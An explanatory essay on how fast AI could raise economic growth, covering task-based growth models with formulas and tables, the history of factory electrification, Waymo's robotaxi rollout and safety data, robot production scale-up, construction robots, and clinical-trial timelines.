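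The build-out therefore disproves the broad claim that rich countries can no longer build anything large quickly. It does not show that construction has become more productive, since a project can finish sooner by using more workers and more expensive equipment. It is also not typical of construction. The five data centres for Anthropic needed about $11 million of debt per megawatt, compared with up to $34 million for the TPU systems, so most of the money goes on manufactured goods. Downing (2026) reports in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* that US spending on data-centre buildings, excluding servers, rose 73 percent in a year to an annual pace of $85 billion. That is still only about 4 percent of American construction spending.

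Money helps less when a project needs the consent of many landowners and agencies. SunZia, a 550-mile line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, needed about 17 years of planning and permits before construction could start in 2023, and construction then took about three years.

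## How much the tasks left to people limit growth

Even if AI developers get all the chips and power they want, production will still depend for some time on tasks that only people can do. Estimates of how much this limits growth seem to conflict. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculates that an infinite supply of software would make Americans just 2 percent richer. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Both results follow from the same simple model, but they differ in how much of the work AI takes over and whether the people who used to do it move to other tasks.

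### Why a scarce task limits total output

Imagine a firm that fits heating systems, which it has to design and then install. Economists describe how two such tasks combine with the formula

Y = (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of design and installation, and a₁ and a₂ are weights that add up to one. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between the two tasks. If design becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to installation, the firm uses about σ percent more design relative to installation. When σ is below one, the firm ends up spending a smaller share of its money on design, and each task is a weak link.

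With σ at 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂.

If design and installation have equal weights and start at 100 units each, output is 100. As with researchers and a fixed stock of chips, ten times as much design raises output only 1.8-fold, and no amount of design can more than double output, because there are still only 100 units of installation.

The same thing happens whenever σ is below one. The power (σ−1)/σ is then negative, so the term for design shrinks towards zero as the amount of design grows, while the term for installation stays the same. As σ approaches zero, the firm needs the tasks in fixed proportions, and extra design adds nothing to output. If σ is one or more, unlimited design is enough to make output unlimited.

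### What free tasks would add

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this model to work out what an economy would gain if AI did some of its tasks without limit and at no cost. Call those tasks' present share of all costs s. The gain takes three steps to derive:

1. In a competitive market, each task's share of costs equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. The tasks that AI will take over therefore contribute s of that sum and the others contribute 1 − s.
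2. When AI makes its tasks unlimited, their terms fall to zero, and the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value.
3. Output is the sum raised to the power σ/(σ−1), so it is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

This assumes that all other inputs stay where they are. Now suppose that people do every task at first, are equally good at all of them, and can move. A share s of workers lose their tasks to AI and join the rest, so each remaining task has 1/(1−s) times as many workers as before. Multiplying the earlier gain by this amount gives

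(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)).

| Share of costs that AI makes free | Nobody moves, σ = 0.5 | Workers move, σ = 0.5 | Workers move, σ near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | Output up 2 percent | Up 4 percent | Up 2 percent |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 95 percent | 20 times | 400 times | 20 times |

If σ is near zero and no workers move to the remaining tasks, there is no gain. The earlier example of programmers and carers, in which output could at most double, belongs in the last column. The 400-fold gain is the product of two factors of 20. The first comes from the remaining tasks getting 20 times as many workers, and the second from the abundance of everything else, which makes up for some of the remaining scarcity.

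### Two percent and twentyfold

Jones's figure comes from the top of the table. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so making it free adds little in every case. If no programmers move to other work, the gain is 2 percent with σ at 0.5 and under 1 percent with σ at 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer. If every programmer moves, the gain is about 4 percent with σ at 0.5.

The example shows what people would gain from unlimited amounts of the software they already use. It is a poor guide to AI that can do an accountant's or an engineer's job, because such an AI would raise s far above 2 percent.

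Binder's figure is at the bottom of the last column, with 95 percent of the work automated and σ near zero. That is the least favourable σ, and a higher one would allow a larger gain. But the calculation also depends on three other conditions. First, the one task in 20 left to people has to take up about a twentieth of all work. If it took up a fifth, output could grow only fivefold. Second, the displaced workers have to be able to do that task, and an accountant can't become an electrician in a month. Third, machinery and materials have to grow twentyfold, which Binder expects automated industry to provide. Binder also predicts that AI would probably be able to do the last tasks by then, but this doesn't follow from the model.

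Jones and Tonetti also consider a case between the two. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP. If cognitive work earns half of that and AI makes it free, s is one third. Output then rises by about 19 percent if σ is 0.3. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) summarises the published version of Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* and also reports a gain of 19 percent, but for replacing half of all inputs. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2.

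In both calculations, the displaced office workers stay idle. If they instead take up physical work and do it as well as the people already doing it, the physical workforce doubles, and the gain in the one-third case rises from 19 percent to about 48 percent with no extra machinery. If machinery doubles as well, output reaches 2.4 times its old level. The 19 percent is therefore best read as the gain before anyone has had time to retrain or build more machinery.

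A task that AI could never do would eventually slow growth again. Jones and Tonetti find that if 5 percent of tasks always needed people, growth would end up at the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Their examples of work that may need people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. But a permanent limit could be a long way off. If output grew twentyfold over 30 years before reaching it, growth would average about 10 percent a year.

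### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use American history to estimate how quickly machines take over tasks, because the formulas do not determine this. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch hardly changes the firm's costs, so it adds almost nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have.

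This gives a simple way to split up the growth of total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people).

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus anything that improves all production at once, such as better product quality. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital received 35 percent of income on average. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplied by capital's share of income, that gap accounts for about 1.3 points of growth a year (0.35 × 3.6), which leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent a year.

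To make these estimates, they needed the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency records. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. It listed at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated how far each had been automated at different dates. For private business as a whole, the estimated share of tasks done by machines rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

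The share of tasks left to people therefore fell from 67 percent to 19 percent. By the formula for workers who move, with σ at 0.3, concentrating labour on so few tasks would have made it about six times as productive, since (0.67 ÷ 0.19)^(1/0.7) ≈ 6. That is slightly more than labour's whole measured gain over the period, so the model attributes none of the gain to people becoming better at individual tasks. Jones and Tonetti find this believable, because they think the difference between a graduate today and one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer is probably small.

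They then estimate that at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over a new task after 1950. Machines would have become extremely good at what they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements would have hardly mattered. If automation stops in 1987 instead, the loss is about 50 percent for shops and software and 20 percent for computer manufacturing. They assume that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly with no new uses for them, which seems unlikely. Slower improvement would have made the losses even greater.

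The 87 percent depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. In a January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called these the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would change. Two months later, the minimum gap between machines and people had fallen from five percentage points a year to three, and the growth lost by stopping automation in 1950 had fallen from essentially all of it to 87 percent. If automation had proceeded at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap for private business would be 0.1 points instead of 3.6, and it would no longer be clear that automation explains most of past growth. ChatGPT's answers are probably right about the direction, since machines do more of the work than in 1950, but the pace is hard to check.

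### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Part of output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research itself. They run the model from 2020 with two sets of numbers. One continues the history of private business, and the other makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, to represent AI as a break with the past.

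| | Like private business since 1950 | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of people's remaining tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7 percent | 4 percent |
| Growth | Rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075 | Starts at 4.2 percent, nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13 percent above the old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

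The model breaks down where it predicts infinite income, because land and energy would run short first. Jones's slides from May 2026 have slightly higher numbers, including growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the computer case.

With each set of numbers, Jones and Tonetti consider three long-run possibilities. If AI eventually does every task, growth explodes, and if some tasks always need people, it eventually slows. The share of tasks left to people could also shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. Whether growth then explodes depends on a number that measures how strongly each round of progress feeds the next. It is approximately

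Φ = (p + x ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ g,

where p is how fast people improve at their tasks, x is the share of their remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the growth of total output. Above one, growth speeds up without limit. Jones and Tonetti assume that p is 0.5 percent and g is 3 percent, which includes population growth. The historical numbers then give (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or almost exactly one, and the computer numbers give about two.

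A more precise calculation puts the historical case at 0.95, so if people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth never explodes but approaches 19 percent a year in the very long run. The three paths stay close for the next 75 years, so over that period it makes almost no difference whether AI eventually does every task or leaves 3 percent to people for ever. Even the cautious simulation therefore predicts a very long delay, with enormous growth still possible later unless some tasks always need people.

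Small changes in σ matter a lot because the historical case is so close to one. If σ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, the approximation would give 1.3, and growth would eventually explode even if people's share of tasks never quite shrank to zero.

### Disagreements over σ and the pace of automation

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machinery. A review of many such studies found an average elasticity of about 0.3, and two newer studies found 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates are upper limits for σ in the model, because firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating new tasks, which makes labour and capital look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves are.

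They also point out that the share of American business income going to computing equipment rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect with a σ below one. But during this period computers mostly did the same kinds of task more cheaply. If AI lets them take over work that people now do, their share of income could rise again even with the same σ.

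The exact value of σ matters most when AI takes over a large share of the work. If cognitive work makes up a third of GDP and AI makes it free, output rises by 14 percent if σ is 0.25, rises by 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and more than triples if σ is 0.75. Nobody has measured σ for an economy in which machines do most of the thinking, and studies of past machinery may not apply.

The blog Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. On this view the pace of automation is what matters, and Jones's is far too slow. His data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI that learns many different tasks had much effect on the economy. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general manual work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

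This disagreement is about the model's inputs, and Bayesian Investor accepts that the model would produce fast growth if automation were fast. The share of tasks left to people halves every 41 years at the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, and every 17 years at the computer industry's 4 percent. Bayesian Investor expects people to lose nearly all the tasks that growth depends on within a few years. Its main evidence is the rapid rise in the length of task that AI can complete in METR's tests. But those are mostly software tasks, and the blog simply asserts that the trend extends to physical work. The claim that σ would stop mattering is also too strong, because the blog expects energy to be one of the remaining limits, and how much an energy shortage would reduce output depends on how easily producers can do without energy.

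Jones's slides use the example of radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training them. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, which Jones attributes to scan reading being only one of their tasks. This supports the idea of weak links within a job, but it is weaker evidence about AI that can also do the other tasks. Conversable Economist, drawing on Jones's essay, suggests a reason for the steady growth of about 2 percent a year that Tyler Cowen could not fully explain. Perhaps growth would have slowed without electricity, engines and computers, and AI may likewise only keep it going.

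Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he also warns that weak links could delay AI's benefits while bringing some harms sooner. For example, someone who wants to damage a financial system needs to break only one link in it.

### Whether people can redesign the work

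Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would direct their research at the tasks that hold them back. The model also treats AI research like any other research, so it doesn't allow AI to improve itself faster than the whole economy improves.

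Some formal work supports Coey about where effort goes. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that learn tasks from data. When tasks substitute poorly for one another, firms put more capital into the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. These results show that weak links can attract the investment that removes them, but not how long that would take.

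Jones and Tonetti's model does allow for one kind of redesign. They define tasks by what they achieve, so "till the soil" is the same task whether a farmer uses a hoe, an ox or a tractor guided by satellite. A firm that rearranges a job so that a simple machine can do it has found a new procedure for an old task, and the historical rate of automation already includes 70 years of such rearrangements. Firms in 1970 also had good reasons to work on their bottlenecks. Coey's objection therefore raises the forecast only if firms become better at redesigning work than they used to be. That is plausible if AI can do the engineering, but neither side has measured whether firms are improving.

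Coey also suggests treating AI agents as digital workers with their own growth equation, since companies can create them faster than they can train people. In the existing model, AI agents are already capital that can replace labour, so this change would mainly let that capital grow faster. Another of Coey's suggestions changes the model more, by letting AI help people with tasks that Jones and Tonetti assume are done by either a person or a machine. If AI helped an electrician find faults and plan the wiring, the electrician would get better at a task that still needed a person. People might then improve by much more than the assumed 0.5 percent a year, and this rate sets long-run growth if some tasks always need people.

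The way tasks are grouped into jobs may also make the gains arrive unevenly. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, considers jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at the next. For example, a lawyer may negotiate better after reading every contract. AI that could read the contracts would add little at first, because the lawyer would still read some of them to keep negotiating well. Automating the remaining tasks in such a group adds more than automating the first few. Disappointing results from partial automation are therefore weak evidence about what full automation would do.

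Growth might also not require AI to remove every weak link. Cold Takes, a blog about the long-run future, argues that it might be enough to automate a small set of activities that feed one another, such as making computers, solar panels, and robots for mining and manufacturing. Binder similarly regards babysitters and lawyers as irrelevant to how fast factories can multiply. In those industries, s could approach 100 percent while staying much lower in the economy as a whole. Output of machines and energy would then grow very fast, while cost disease held back GDP.

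### American growth in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, as Axios reported in November in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. That is close to the 4.2 percent growth at which Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry simulation starts, but it covers only one quarter, while the simulated growth lasts for years and then accelerates. The government had raised its estimate because of consumer spending and because the AI building boom was driving business investment. Building data centres adds to GDP even if the AI they house never raises productivity.

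Productivity is the better comparison, and its growth looks more ordinary. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. It was higher than the 1.5 percent a year that Syverson gives for the 2010s, but well below the rate of 1995 to 2004.

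Economists' forecasts of AI's effect over a decade fit these figures about equally well. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts it at 0.7. Adding 0.7 to the rate of the 2010s gives 2.2 percent, close to the current figure. But labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment, as they have been doing, so the match proves little. Binder separately objects that Acemoglu's estimate essentially holds AI at its 2023 abilities.

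The figures are most useful for testing the fast simulation. It has growth above 4 percent in every year from 2020, and nothing like that has happened, so its original dates are wrong. The figures don't rule out the same path with a later start. The slow simulation is nearly impossible to test. In the January version of the paper, output was 4 percent above its old trend by 2040, which is an average of 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. If yearly growth varies around its trend by about 2 points, as it roughly has since 1950, it would take about 400 years of data to distinguish an extra 0.2 points from chance. An extra 2.2 points, as at the start of the computer case, would show up in three or four years.

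Workers' share of income may reveal automation sooner. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929 (*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, International Business Times, December 2026). In Jones and Tonetti's model, this share falls when machines take over new tasks and rises when they get better at tasks they already do. The fall is thus consistent with automation spreading faster than before. But the model assumes perfect competition, so it leaves out unusually high profits, and a few very profitable companies could lower workers' share without automating anything.

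## How fast machines enter physical work

Jones and Tonetti's slow and fast scenarios differ mainly in how quickly machines take over the tasks people still do. In physical work, that pace depends on when a machine can first do a job well enough and how long buyers then take to adopt it widely. Widespread adoption took under a year for the first Covid vaccines and about forty years for electric motors in factories.

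### Electric motors in factories

In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside them. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and when a shaft broke, a whole room might stop.

Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires* how electricity replaced this system in stages. Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. They put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Later they gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

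Factories that electrified gained more from rearranging their machines than from saving energy. Group motors typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so an owner saved less than 1 percent overall. Removing the shafts let manufacturers arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and change one department without stopping the others. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia, said in 1901 that electrically driven factories often produced 20 or 30 percent more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His evidence came from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify, so it may overstate what an average factory would have gained.

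By 1904 most engineers expected nearly every large machine to have its own motor eventually. But electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, just over half in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Productivity was also slow to rise. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electricity was probably not the only cause, because manufacturers were also copying Henry Ford's assembly line and keeping their workers for longer.

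Paul David and Gavin Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. The money for an old factory is already spent, so its owner compares only its running cost with the full cost of a new one. Suppose the old factory costs $80 per unit to run, while a new one would cost $60 per unit to run plus $30 per unit for the building and machines. The owner keeps the old factory because the new one would cost $90 in total, even though it would be cheaper to run. If a better design cut the new factory's running cost to $40, the total would be $70 and the owner would replace the old factory immediately.

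Two other changes made new factories more attractive after about 1914. Utilities sold power much more cheaply, partly because they escaped regulation by town governments and built large regional networks. Industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent relative to other prices in a decade, as mass immigration from Europe ended.

AI that could design factories might have shortened the twenty years or so that engineers took to learn how to make good use of electric motors. It would have done less to speed the replacement of old buildings that were still sound, unless its designs were good enough to justify scrapping them. AI could also weaken the incentive to adopt new machinery that high wages gave manufacturers in the 1920s. If office workers lost their jobs to AI and competed for manual ones, manual wages would fall and firms would have less reason to buy robots.

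### Driverless taxis

People in the industry expected driverless cars much sooner than they arrived. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Waymo arranged in 2018 to buy up to 62,000 minivans, but in October 2026 its whole fleet was 4,000 cars (Dimauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

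Waymo's experience in Arizona and California helps to separate the causes of the delay. In Arizona, Waymo began driving with nobody at the wheel in 2017, but opened a driverless service to the public only in October 2020, in about 50 square miles of the Phoenix suburbs. Arizona placed very few restrictions on driverless cars, and Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, had plenty of money, so the delay until 2020 was mostly because the technology wasn't ready. In San Francisco, Waymo started carrying its own employees without a driver in March 2022, and California let it charge the public for such rides in August 2023. Regulation therefore delayed Waymo there by at most about a year and a half, and it was still improving its cars during that time.

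Regulators sometimes intervened because the cars were not good enough. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

Driverless mining trucks are another useful comparison, because they run on private land away from ordinary traffic. Mining companies have used them since 2008 but had only roughly 2,000 by 2024, so public roads and their regulators can't be the whole explanation for slow adoption.

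Waymo is now expanding faster. It operates in 15 American cities and wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, Collins (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. It hopes to have 20,000 a year later, using a $5 billion loan. The first target looks ambitious because Waymo would have to double its fleet in ten weeks, and the previous 60 percent increase took about a year. Even 20,000 cars would be only one for every 14,000 vehicles registered in the United States. But Waymo now enters new territory more quickly. In October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. That is about five times the area of the original Phoenix service.

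Cost is now a larger obstacle. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Empty driving adds to the expense. According to data from the state regulator, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California that quarter had no passenger, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Staff also had to help the cars remotely about once every 200 miles.

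Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But over the whole quarter, rides fell 3 percent from the previous quarter, while miles rose 18 percent. This may be partly because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months and returned to them only gradually. In August the regulator approved an expansion covering 18 counties, which Waymo said it would enter gradually, so permission is no longer the main constraint in much of California. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state during the quarter, about 0.04 percent of all driving there.

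### Evidence that the cars are safe

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that people would typically report to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The advantage was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo did slightly worse than people, though on a small sample.

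Waymo's own figures are similar. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries over 271 million driverless miles. The cars are evidently good enough for most of the places where they run, but Waymo chose those places, so the figures are little help in predicting how the cars would perform in snowbound villages.

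Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. To be 95 percent confident that a driverless fleet does better, a statistician needs it to cover

miles needed = 3 ÷ human death rate

without a single death. At the American rate of 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 230 million miles. One death raises the distance to about 365 million. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. Its 271 million miles are therefore not quite enough by this test, even if human drivers caused every one of those crashes.

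Better AI doesn't remove the need for those miles, but a larger fleet drives them sooner. Waymo took about six years of public service to pass 271 million miles. At the pace of its California cars in the third quarter, it would drive another 271 million in two years, and a fleet five times as large would take five months. Gathering evidence therefore takes longest when a machine is new and few are in use.

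### Making robots in large numbers

Even if developers had a robot tomorrow that could do most manual work, manufacturers would need years to make it in large numbers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how many they could make, starting from present output.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
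| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

The doubling time for humanoid robots is a poor guide to future growth. Makers started with a few hundred robots a year, and most buyers want them for research or publicity because humanoids can't yet do much useful work. The doubling time for four-legged robots is more reliable. Companies use them for inspection and security, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600.

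Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière looked at wars to see how much a surge in demand could speed up production. The table shows the factor by which output multiplied each year.

| Product | Before the surge | During the surge |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
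| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases considered most comparable, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four-legged robots doubles every ten months, which is a multiple of 2.3 a year. Increasing that by a factor of 1.4 gives 3.2 a year, or a doubling every seven months, and a factor of 2.2 gives a doubling every five months. This range leaves out synthetic rubber, which grew from almost nothing, and drones, whose multiple rose by a factor of only 1.2. Drones are the product in the table most like a robot, so the lower end of the range seems safer. But a robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to its makers than any of these goods.

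The first delay is building factories. Tesla began making trial cars in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground, and Denain and Rivière think a Chinese robot factory could take six to nine months if cost didn't matter. Ten to twelve months is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although converting an American car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people, which are small numbers for a country with a large car industry.

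Most humanoid robot parts are plentiful. Manufacturers already make seven billion cameras a year. The scarce parts are precision gears called reducers, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A simple humanoid needs six of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year. If all of them went into humanoids, they would be enough for 500,000 robots, about thirty times the output of 2025. The supply of another type of reducer sets the same limit. Suppliers can expand production because reducers need tolerances of micrometres, while chips need nanometres, and reducers don't need clean rooms.

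Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. By the end of 2030, they could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if gear supply expands aggressively. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simple hands. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers copied this design, each robot might need three times as many gears. Those makers would have to choose between more robots and better hands, unless software made up for the limits of simple grippers, as it already has for some precise tasks.

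If a year's production of ten million humanoids worked around the clock at a human pace, each would do the work of about four full-time employees. Together they would replace roughly 40 million workers, only a little over 1 percent of the world's workforce. The estimates assume that people run the factories, though Binder expects robots to take over building robots later. The first few years of any industrial explosion would probably look more like Epoch's figures than Binder's yearly doublings.

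### Robots in warehouses and on building sites

For now, robots' limited abilities restrict their use more than manufacturing capacity does. Figure, an American robot maker, ran humanoid robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina for eleven months in 2025. The company says they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts into a welding machine in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. This shows that a humanoid can keep up a real factory job, but the job was a single repetitive task, and car companies have used robotic arms for similar tasks since the 1960s. Agility Robotics reported the same year that its humanoid Digit had moved 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia.

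Simpler robots do far more work. Amazon had a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025, thirteen years after buying the company that made its first ones. Many are low wheeled machines that carry shelves to people. Amazon designs its buildings around them, much as manufacturers in the 1920s designed factories around motors, so they don't need to cope with an ordinary building. Amazon's newer robot Vulcan, which has a sense of touch, can handle about three quarters of the types of item Amazon stocks, and people handle the rest.

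Robotic arms are a mature product, but they have spread unevenly. In 2023, South Korea had about 1,000 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with about 300 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. American manufacturers could have bought the same arms. South Korea makes more cars and electronics relative to its size, which explains part of the gap.

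Most robots on building sites do one narrow task. Hilti sells one that drills holes in ceilings by following a digital plan, and Dusty Robotics makes one that prints wall positions on floors. SAM, an American bricklaying machine on sale since 2015, can lay bricks several times as fast as a mason on a long, straight wall. But a mason still has to smooth the mortar and build the corners, and most contractors still lay bricks by hand. In 2024 AES, a power company, introduced a robot that lifts solar panels into place, and said the robot could cut installation time and cost by as much as half. Solar farms suit robots unusually well because the work repeats the same step thousands of times on open ground.

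A house has few steps like that, so a robot's flexibility probably matters more to construction than its speed. If marking floors and drilling ceilings took 3 percent of a project's labour and robots did all of it, the builder would save that 3 percent, minus the cost of moving the robots between sites. Robots that could switch between many tasks would save much more. They would also suit the small firms common in American homebuilding, which can't keep a specialised machine busy.

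### Experiments and clinical trials

Medicine has delays of a different kind, because a drug takes time to work and a disease takes time to develop. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, studied drug trials from 2011 to 2020. It found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the first test in people to approval. Small safety trials took 2.3 years, early tests of whether the drug works took 3.6, large trials took 3.3 and regulatory review took 1.3. About 8 percent of the drugs that entered safety trials won approval.

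Covid vaccines show how much of this time people can avoid. The American company Moderna and government scientists settled on a design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, thanks to years of work on related viruses. AI could hardly have shortened that stage. The first volunteer got a dose in March, the large trial began in July and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. The process took eleven months instead of many years mainly because the government paid for manufacturing before anyone knew if the vaccine worked, and companies and regulators overlapped stages that they would normally run in sequence.

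Even so, researchers running the large trial had to wait for people to catch the disease. About 15,000 of the 30,000 volunteers received a placebo, and the researchers planned to compare the two groups once about 150 people had fallen ill. If 0.5 percent of the placebo group fell ill each month, there would be 75 cases a month, and the trial would take two months. Doubling the number of volunteers would halve the wait, just as a larger fleet of cars collects evidence sooner. Researchers can also infect volunteers deliberately where a good treatment exists. American regulators approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 based largely on such a study, which had fewer than 200 volunteers.

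Recruiting more volunteers doesn't speed up a trial when the drug's effect is slow to appear. The main trial of lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, followed each patient for 18 months, because memory declines too slowly to show a difference much sooner. Researchers can instead measure something that changes earlier, such as the protein deposits that lecanemab removes from the brain, and regulators first approved the drug on that basis. But early signs can mislead. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, until a trial in 1989 found that two of them increased deaths. AI might find more reliable early signs, but researchers would still need long trials to check that those signs predict what happens to patients.

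Suppose a trial takes 40 months: 10 for preparation and analysis, 18 to find patients and 12 to follow the last patient. If AI cut preparation and analysis to 1 month and halved the time needed to find patients, the trial would last 22 months. More than half of that would be follow-up, which planning cannot shorten.

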